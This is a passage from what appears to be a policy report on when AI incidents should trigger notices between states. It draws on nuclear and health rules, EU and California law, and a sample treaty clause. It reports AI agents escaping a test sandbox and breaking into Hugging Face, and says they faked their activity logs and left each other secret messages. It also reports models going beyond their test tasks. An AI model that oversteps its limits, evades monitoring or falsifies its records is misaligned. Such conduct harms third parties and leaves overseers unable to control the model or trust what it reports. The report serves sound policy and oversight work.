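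The focal points were good at recognizing notifiable events. The experts considered five of the ten events notifiable, including a pneumonia that was killing health workers, and between 76% and 91% of focal points agreed on each. But on the four events that the experts would not have reported, the median agreement was only 51%. The experts could not decide on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of focal points wanted to report.

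One event that divided the focal points involved accidental blast and burn injuries. Nearly all of them accepted that the event would not spread abroad or disrupt trade. Some of the disagreement probably arose because a bad accident can easily seem both serious and unexpected, and the rule then requires a notification even though it is of little use to other countries.

About 64% of focal points broke the rule at least once by making a decision that contradicted their own answers, for example by finding two criteria met and then deciding not to notify. Such contradictions affected 15% of all the assessments, but the seven experts made none.

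As the researchers acknowledge, nobody in the study had anything to lose by reporting a fictitious outbreak, so real notifications may well be rarer. Two of the five researchers also worked for the WHO department responsible for the regulations.

A second study, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), tested the questions against 175 past cases of new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each case, using only what people had known at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

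Annex 2 would have required states to report 44 of the 46 events the experts picked. It would also have required them to report 80 of the 129 events that turned out not to matter internationally, which is nearly two needless reports for every useful one.

Most of the needless reports came from the questions about seriousness and novelty. In Edelstein and colleagues' study, the single investigator's answers matched the experts' later view only half the time on seriousness and 58% of the time on novelty, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. One investigator's answers cannot show how much officials in different countries would disagree, so the 81% figure is compatible with Haustein and colleagues' finding that focal points often disagreed about the risk of spread.

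Both teams thought the false alarms acceptable as long as states sent few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading an unnecessary message. Edelstein and colleagues suggested stricter definitions of "serious" and "unusual" if the number grew. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 focal points for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012), and half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Thresholds would make the answers more consistent for familiar diseases, but nobody can set one in advance for an unknown disease.

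### What each trigger misses and what it reports needlessly

The nuclear trigger depends on physical effects abroad, while the health trigger also covers novelty, uncertainty and the likely reaction of other governments. The difference is clearest in a near miss. Suppose a design fault brings a reactor within minutes of a meltdown before the operators save it. A release is then no longer likely, so the convention requires no notice, even though other countries may be running reactors with the same fault. Those countries would have to rely on voluntary channels, such as INES or the incident reporting system that the IAEA set up in 1983. The same event could qualify as serious and unexpected under questions like those in Annex 2.

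The nuclear test produces few needless warnings. Most mishaps at nuclear plants never threaten anyone outside the plant, let alone in another country, so a notice under the convention is a strong sign that something is wrong. A notification to the WHO is a weaker sign of serious danger.

Annex 2 works less well for a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm with no clear start or end, such as antibiotic resistance. One fictitious event in the study by Haustein and colleagues was the local appearance of a bacterium resistant to every available drug. Most focal points considered it serious but could not agree on whether it was unusual, since resistance has been growing for years. The longer a harm goes on, the harder it is to call it unexpected. Edelstein and colleagues found that Annex 2 handled drug resistance about as well as other problems, but their cases were separate events that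 somebody had noticed and dated. The nuclear convention applies only to accidents, so it is no better suited to slow harms.

The health trigger is also narrower in practice than on paper. Anema and colleagues found that 95% of focal points had access to data on new types of human influenza, but only 39% had access to data on chemical contamination and 29% to data on radioactive spills, though the regulations cover all three. A focal point in a health ministry cannot assess an event that another ministry has not told it about.

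Both triggers leave the first decision to the government with the most to lose from reporting. But outsiders can challenge that decision more easily under the health rules, because Annex 2 lists four questions for deciding what must be reported. If a newspaper reports that an unexplained pneumonia has killed several nurses, WHO can go through the questions itself and point to two "yes" answers. Under the nuclear rules, a government worried about a reactor across the border can only argue about what "radiological safety significance" means.

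## Writing a trigger for AI incidents

Two laws already define the AI incidents that a company must report to its own government. The European Union's AI Act calls them "serious incidents" and California's SB 53 calls them "critical safety incidents". Negotiators could borrow either definition for a duty on states to report incidents to one another. But both laws mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed, and California officials said that a much-publicized break-in by AI agents in July 2026 fell below the state's threshold.

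### What companies must already report

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

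All four items describe harm that has already happened. The item on fundamental rights is a partial exception, since a company can violate someone's rights without injuring anyone.

California's law covers "frontier models", which it defines by the enormous amount of computing power used to train them. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

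- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

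A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, only deception by a model is reportable before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. This gap was introduced late in the drafting. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the definition's items on stolen weights and loss of control. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost unchanged in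 laws that take effect in 2027.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test for the international case. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI law and from the rules for health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes them in order:

1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident?
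2. Scope: do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did a developer lose control of a system?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single incident from here on.
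5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Spread: do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a failure that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. A "yes" at the third step leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has suffered harm, and so does severe harm that spreads across borders. A near miss usually leads to an alert, as does an incident that matters to other countries but is not severe.

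Gomez and colleagues left out novelty, which is one of the four questions in Annex 2 of the health regulations. They reasoned that an incident does not need an international response just because it is new. Leaving out novelty should reduce false alarms, since the novelty question produced many of the needless reports in the study by Edelstein and colleagues. They also left out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in time.

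The researchers then applied the criteria to ten cases, most of them from a public database of AI incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
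| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to undo |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to undo |
| Researchers found an open database with 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
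| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Not severe, but a sign of wider risk |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmation that AI played a part |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use was out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause the attack |

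The results do not measure how accurate the criteria are, because the researchers chose the cases and graded them without an outside panel. Some outcomes also depended on judgment. The researchers escalated both the Grok images and the harm to ChatGPT users, although neither reached the second-highest level in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. They acknowledge that the scale handles psychological harm and loss of dignity badly.

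The ricin case shows a risk in asking about causation first. Early in an investigation, the police may not know whether a suspect got help from a chatbot. If "not confirmed" leads to "discard", the test could drop the kind of case that other governments would most want to hear about. The health regulations handle this better because they require officials to reassess an event when they learn more.

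### Three weaknesses in the current laws

Gomez and colleagues also used the exercise to look for flaws in the EU and California rules. The most serious is that the rules require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer that discovers a theft of its weights will probably never see what the thief does with them, and the people who could see the damage will not know about the theft. The researchers would require a report before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage. The health regulations make a single case of smallpox reportable for similar reasons.

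The laws also judge incidents one at a time. Each of the Grok images might rank at level 2 or 3 for severity, but the researchers put the millions of images together at level 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Combining AI incidents is harder because they may involve several competing companies. The Russian campaign did not show up in any AI developer's data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors pieced it together, which is a good reason to let governments start the process without waiting for a company's report.

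Some thresholds are also too hard to apply under time pressure. An engineer dealing with a runaway system cannot work out within hours whether it has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's figures are much clearer, but so high that a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people would fall below them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. The EU's banking rules offer a model, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. For AI, the equivalents might be the number of outside systems an agent has entered or how long it acted before anyone stopped it.

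The same paper describes another blind spot, for standing conditions, which matters most in a gradual loss of control.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Their only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

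The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to escape the sandbox. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for users around the world, might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, they broke into its servers and took the solutions from its database. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

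Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days in July, and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized message board (the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which investigated with OpenAI's permission.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later found that its agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

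Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it said an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but did not say whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

### The breach under California and EU law

Under SB 53, three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is deception, which has three parts. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part in July and thought it was uncertain whether the incident met any of them.

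One requirement was that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report made this requirement easier to satisfy. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

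The exclusion for tests can be read in two ways, and its wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading. The law excludes only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the exclusion to cover OpenAI's evaluation.

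The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A theft of test answers is far less serious than 50 deaths, but the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help is plainly relevant to that risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need a report before they can decide such a question, so a materially higher risk makes little sense as a condition for reporting.

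California officials concluded that there was no duty to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings, but the office later defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and in September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans.

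OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach arguably falls outside Article 3(49) because it did not cause any of the four listed harms. However, non-binding guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and a company that ignored it would risk trouble with its regulator. SB 53 has no comparable category, since an autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it causes mass casualties or enormous damage.

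So the Commission's guidance probably explains the different outcomes more than the definitions do. The notification also led to an investigation, which the AI Office opened after finding OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article in the American law and security publication Lawfare, argues that the breach was reportable under the EU rules but warns that future incidents may not be. One possible example had already happened. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It is hard to find any of the four harms in that case, but the same failure in a more dangerous model could be disastrous.

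It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. An international trigger should explicitly cover these models, because developers often run their most capable systems internally for months with fewer safeguards.

### The breach under the international tests

The questions in Annex 2 need only small changes to work for AI. The question about the spread of disease would instead cover significant risk of harm in other countries, and the question about travel and trade would cover whether other governments are likely to block or restrict the AI system. A state that answered "yes" to two of the questions would still have to notify.

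The Hugging Face breach was clearly unexpected, and OpenAI called it unprecedented. It also posed a significant risk abroad, because the agents had stolen credentials from a platform that developers use worldwide. These two findings are enough for a notification, even if officials disagree about how serious the breach was. Officials could have reached this answer on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. California's test for deception would not have helped then, because it depends on what happened between a model and its developer.

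The result under the eight criteria depends on what "loss of control" means. AI caused the breach and no military exclusion applies, so the assessor soon reaches the step for immediate escalation. The agents ignored OpenAI's limits and attacked another company for days, which many people would call a loss of control. But OpenAI could still shut the models down, and it later deactivated the prototype. An assessor who asked only whether the developer could stop the system might say that OpenAI never lost control.

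If so, the assessor next looks for a pattern. Agents from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside companies' systems, so the assessor might group the cases. Their combined harm would probably still not be severe. The last criterion would then produce an alert, because other developers test their models in similar sandboxes. One phrase therefore determines whether the result is a call for international coordination or a request to share information, and a treaty would have to define it.

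### A short list or a general test

Gomez and colleagues' third criterion is in effect a short list of events that states would always report. Such a list is quick to apply and gives states fewer excuses for not reporting. For example, when a company tells its government that someone has stolen the weights of a leading model, nobody has to debate how serious or unusual the theft is.

The theft of model weights is the easiest item to define, because it either happened or did not. The list would have to exclude models whose weights the developer has already published, and set a capability threshold so that states do not have to report the theft of simple models such as spam filters.

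A system outside its developer's control is harder to define. A broad definition would cover any system that acts against its instructions on someone else's computers. This would include the Hugging Face breach, but also an episode described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. A narrower definition, covering only systems that the developer cannot stop, would avoid alarming foreign governments over incidents like this. But it would also miss the Hugging Face breach, so it works only alongside a general test.

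A trigger for help with mass-casualty weapons should not capture ordinary questions about pathogens and poisons. Students and researchers ask chatbots such questions all the time, and most of the answers are in textbooks. SB 53's wording is useful here because it refers to "expert-level assistance" and excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form.

The bigger weakness of any list is that its drafters can include only the dangers they have thought of. In 2003, no list included SARS. A general test can cover surprises, but the officials who apply it will sometimes disagree, as the focal points did in the study by Haustein and colleagues. The sensible solution is to use both, as Annex 2 does, with a short list for events that leave no time for discussion and a few questions for everything else.

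### False alarms and near misses

A general test for AI could easily produce too many notifications, as the health rules already do. Almost every AI service also has users in many countries, so nearly every incident would count as crossing a border. A better criterion would be a significant risk of harm in another country. Under that wording, the visa forms would be unexpected but would meet none of the other conditions, so a government would not have to report them abroad.

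The company should still report the same episode to its own government, which has more use for minor cases and can spot patterns in them. Anthropic did report it, and a White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Wide reporting at home works well with a narrower trigger between states, provided that the government reads the reports.

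Near misses need separate treatment. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require anyone to report them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends making such reports mandatory and including incidents during training, testing and internal use. If OpenAI had caught its agents just after they escaped the sandbox, Hugging Face would have suffered no harm, but any other developer using the same package software would still have had the same vulnerability. A foreign government would want to know about this, but would not need to alert its ministers immediately.

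The duty to share near misses should therefore cover only failures that other developers or countries probably have too, because otherwise it would cover every blocked hacking attempt. It should lead to an alert, not an emergency notification.

Ordinary test results should not count as near misses. Developers try to make their models misbehave, and a duty to report every success would discourage them from testing. A single experiment can produce both an ordinary result and a possible incident. KQED describes one in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed-off computer system and send a message. The model did so, which was only a test result. It then went further and built a route to the wider internet, and a trigger should treat that step as a possible incident.

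### A sample trigger clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or official proposal. It leaves the deadline, the content of the notice and the recipients to other articles. An annex that the parties can update would set the capability threshold.

> 1. This article applies to AI systems that run on a state's territory, belong to a company under its jurisdiction or cause an incident on its territory. It also covers systems that a company is training, testing or using internally.
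>
> 2. A state shall notify the other parties when it has reason to believe that any of the following has happened or is happening, whether or not anyone has suffered harm:
>    - (a) someone has copied without permission the unpublished weights of a model above the capability threshold;
>    - (b) an AI system is acting against the instructions of its developer or operator, and they cannot stop it or cannot confirm that they have stopped it;
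>    - (c) an AI system has given someone expert-level help, beyond what public sources offer, with making or using a weapon that could cause mass casualties.
>
> 3. A state shall also notify the other parties of any other AI incident if the answer to at least two of these questions is "yes":
>    - (a) Is the actual or likely harm serious?
>    - (b) Is the incident unusual or unexpected?
>    - (c) Is there a significant risk of harm in another state?
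>    - (d) Is there a significant risk that other states will block or restrict the AI system?
>
> 4. When several incidents appear to have the same cause, the state shall answer the questions in paragraph 3 for all of them together.
>
> 5. If the state does not yet know whether AI caused an event, or cannot answer the questions in paragraph 3, it shall consult the other parties and reassess the event as it learns more.
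>
> 6. A state shall send an alert about a near miss if other developers or states probably use systems with the same failure.
>
> 7. A state need not report a test in which an AI system did only what the test asked and stayed inside the test environment.
>
> 8. A state may notify the other parties of any other AI incident, including one that involves a military system.

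## Setting the deadline and the content of the notice

The sample trigger clause does not set a deadline for the notice or specify its contents. The nuclear convention requires states to give notice "forthwith", while WHO's members set limits in hours. Neither approach would work unchanged for AI, because most of the delay can occur before a government hears of the incident.

### "Forthwith" or a number of hours

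Article 2 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and then send them fuller information "promptly". The convention does not specify either deadline in hours.

One advantage of this vagueness is that a government can never claim to have time left. Under a 24-hour limit, a government could lawfully wait until the evening to report a radioactive release that its engineers expected at noon. The drawback is that moderate delays are hard to judge. A delay like the Soviet Union's in 1986 is not "forthwith" on any reading, but lawyers could argue about whether six or twelve hours is, and there is usually no court to decide.

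The health regulations set deadlines in hours. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), requires a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of its "assessment of public health information". An annex requires national officials to be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours and then notify WHO immediately. CDC, the US public health agency, describes the combined duty as 48 hours to assess and 24 hours to report.

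In the health rules, the 24-hour deadline to notify runs from the end of a government's assessment, not from the first illness or the first doctor's warning, so a government can postpone the deadline by continuing to assess. The 48-hour limit on assessment only partly solves this, because it describes a capacity that states must build and applies to reports that have already reached national officials. Clinics and provinces must act "immediately", with no set number of hours.

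A limit of 72 hours is also generous. Soviet television announced the Chernobyl accident within 68 hours of the fire alarm. In 2003 China's health ministry informed WHO about SARS three days after Guangdong had informed Beijing. Under the health rules' time limits, neither national government was clearly late. However, recognising that a burning reactor is serious does not take the two days allowed for assessment, and the annex does not let officials delay the notice once they have finished assessing the event.

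Other deadlines in the health regulations start earlier, when a state receives information. A state must, as far as practicable, inform WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a health risk abroad, such as an infected traveler. The deadline for answering a WHO verification request also runs from receipt. Officials can usually prove when a message arrived, which is much easier than proving when they finished assessing it.

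The EU's AI Act sets two deadlines for companies. *Article 73*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, requires a company to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and a serious incident. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Fifteen days is far too long for an international warning, but the structure would suit a treaty. A state would have to notify others immediately once it had reason to believe a reportable incident had occurred, and in any case within a fixed number of hours after any of its authorities received the first credible report. Starting the count when *any* authority receives a report would give central governments a reason to make their provinces and regulators pass reports on.

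### What the nuclear and health notices contain

The first nuclear message is short. A state has to report that an accident has happened, what kind of accident it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. Article 5 lists the fuller information that must follow:

- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
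- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of radiation monitoring
- protective measures outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time.

Much of this information is a forecast. A neighboring country must predict where the radioactive material will land, and the height of the release affects how far the wind will carry it. The notices required by the convention would have filled the main gaps in the 1986 Soviet announcement.

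A health notification focuses more on what officials have already found. The state must report any health measures it has taken in response to the event. It must then keep sending WHO, where possible, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, the conditions affecting the spread of the disease, and case definitions, which are the criteria doctors use to decide whether a patient counts as a case. When necessary, the state must also report its difficulties and the support it needs.

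An AI notice could borrow from both lists. The nearest equivalent to the height of a radioactive release is an AI system's access to passwords, money, computing power and network connections, which determines how far the system can go next. The equivalent of a case definition is a set of technical signs, such as the addresses an agent has contacted, that would let a hospital in Brazil recognize the same attack in its own records. The item on support also matters, because a government may need a foreign cloud company to shut down servers that the government cannot reach itself.

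The notice should have a separate line for the location of any copies of the model. Unlike a reactor, a model's weights can be copied, and a thief can put copies in many places without leaving a trace in most of them. Often nobody will know where the copies are, and other governments would want to be told that too.

Some of this information would be dangerous to share widely. If an agent has used an unknown flaw in common software, a notice describing the flaw could teach attackers to exploit it before anyone has fixed it. The nuclear convention lets recipients use the information without restriction unless the notifying state provides it in confidence. An AI treaty could use the same exception. A state could then warn everyone about the affected software but give the technical details only to those who can repair it.

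### A short first notice that may be wrong

The Hugging Face breach shows why the first notice has to be short. On 16 July 2026, when the company disclosed the attack, the US government could have told other countries that an AI agent system of unknown origin had stolen credentials from a platform their developers used. Developers abroad could have started replacing their passwords that day. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later, and METR's findings came only in August. If the government had waited for the full account, the notice would have lost most of its practical value.

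Existing rules accept incomplete notices. The nuclear convention requires a state to send only the data "as then available", then further information at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends. The notifying state must also respond promptly to affected states' questions, as far as reasonably practicable. Article 73 of the AI Act lets a company submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

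A notice can also be wrong, which is more awkward for the government that sent it. If Moscow had passed on its energy minister's first information about Chernobyl early on Saturday, the notice would have badly understated the danger. But Sweden and Poland would have known where to look and could have started taking measurements about two days sooner.

With AI, the system itself may be a source of false information. METR found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable method for minimizing the problem. A company could therefore give its government a false account without knowing it.

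A government that expects other states to punish it for mistakes will wait to report until it is sure. The EU has dealt with the same problem for companies. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the same assurance in connection with the European Commission's reporting template.

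This protection should not cover deliberate falsehoods, such as a claim that an outbreak is under control when officials know otherwise. Foreign governments often cannot tell a lie from a mistake at the time, but it would be easier to do so later if each answer in the notice had a label such as "confirmed". A state that used that label for an answer its officials had never checked could not easily blame the confusion of the first day.

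The following article is illustrative, like the trigger clause, and leaves the deadline for the first notice aside.

> In its first notice, a state shall say, as far as it knows, which AI system is involved, who developed and operates it, what it did and when, whether it is still running, whether anyone can stop it, where copies of it may be, and what other states should check. The state shall mark each answer as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and shall not delay the notice because an answer is unknown. In later notices, it shall add the suspected cause, the measures taken, any help it needs, technical signs by which others can recognize the system, and the system's access to accounts, money and computing power. It shall send an update at least once a day until it has confirmed that the system has stopped, and shall correct any earlier answer as soon as it learns that the answer was wrong.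 A notice is not an admission of fault. An honest mistake in a notice is not a breach of this agreement.

### The deadlines companies face today

A government usually learns of an AI incident from the company involved, so the company's deadline comes first. Current rules in Europe and the United States differ widely.

| Rule | Deadline for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but based on a binding duty |
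| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Formally applies from 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, otherwise 15 days | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
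| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on how people use the AI, for example to identify faces. The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it is the relevant one for an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

Article 73's duty to report took effect on 2 August 2026 but probably doesn't apply to any system yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that 2 August 2026 remained the starting date for provisions that were not yet in force and that lawmakers had not postponed, and Article 73 is one of them. But the amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027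 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Even after December 2027, older systems in the first group will come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only the code sets deadlines in days. Developers that have not signed the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Negotiators on an AI convention could similarly put "forthwith"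 in the treaty and the maximum number of hours in an annex that is easier to change.

The code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a failing power grid, plausibly because investigators may need time to connect a death to an AI system, while a grid failure is obvious and can spread. California instead reserves its short deadline for physical danger. The Hugging Face breach threatened nobody's life, so OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it even if it had been reportable there. The European approach is better for warnings between states, because foreign governments can still act against a harm that is spreading.

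### Adding up the deadlines

Suppose a Californian company discovers a reportable incident that poses no immediate physical danger, and the United States has accepted an AI treaty with the same deadlines as the health regulations. The company has 15 days to report the incident. The government then has 48 hours to assess it and 24 hours to notify other states, so a warning could lawfully take 18 days to reach them. If the incident threatened someone's life, the company would have 24 hours to report it, and the warning could take up to four days.

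| Arrangement | Company (days) | Assessment (days) | Notification (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ordinary limit | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| The same, without time for assessment | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| EU code's limit for cybersecurity breaches | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| RAISE Act's limit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 24-hour limit for the company | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, without time for assessment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

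Shortening the company's limit would save the most time. Cutting it from 15 days to 24 hours would save 14 days, while a government that took no time at all would save only three. One amendment to a domestic law could therefore achieve more than months of diplomatic negotiation over the 48 hours. Once companies have to report within a day, however, the assessment takes up half of the remaining time and becomes the next thing to shorten.

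If OpenAI had discovered the six-day attack on Hugging Face on its first day and everyone had then used all the time allowed, the 18-day sequence would have produced a warning 12 days after the attack ended. With the four-day sequence, the warning would have come two days before the attack ended.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, has already proposed that developers notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after they discover an incident. He bases the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a model, the developer would write down its argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Staff could recognize many incidents quickly because they would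 have done part of the assessment in advance. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's internal prototype.

The totals in the table are legal maximums, and a responsible company might telephone within the hour. They assume that California passes the report to the federal government without delay, and they leave out the time before anyone discovers the incident. If a model's weights are public, its developer often cannot see what other people's copies are doing, so its deadline may never start. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to the other businesses involved in deploying a model.

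### What haste costs in accuracy

A company that reports within 24 hours will often not know the cause of an incident, how far it has spread or whether AI was responsible, so some notices will turn out to be needless. The health trigger already leads to many such notices, and removing the time for assessment would probably lead to more. States can tolerate this if the sender says what it is unsure of and withdraws false alarms quickly. But if false alarms become routine, officials will stop treating notices as urgent.

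The worst mistake would be to blame the wrong party, because the accusation may lead to retaliation before it can be corrected, while a wrong figure is easy to correct the next day. On 16 July, an official who felt obliged to name the attacker might well have suspected a foreign government. States must therefore be allowed to answer "unknown" when asked who developed or operates the system.

Reporting also takes time from the people trying to stop the system. Five short answers should take them minutes, while a full report on causes could take weeks. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incident reports and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. If governments agreed on a common form in advance, engineers would not have to decide what to include during an emergency, and recipients could compare reports from different companies.

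Early notice can even help the company's own investigation. Under Article 73, a company investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the AI system in ways that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that reports early can therefore make such changes sooner.

The deadline for states should depend on how much judgment the trigger requires. Officials can quickly recognize the incidents on the sample clause's short list, such as a theft of model weights, so the limit for these could be 24 hours from the moment any authority receives a credible report. For other incidents, a state could have 48 hours from the same moment to assess the incident and send the notice. If companies had to report within 24 hours of discovering an incident, other states would receive a warning within two days of discovery for incidents on the short list and within three days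 for the rest.

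## Getting the warning from a company to a foreign government

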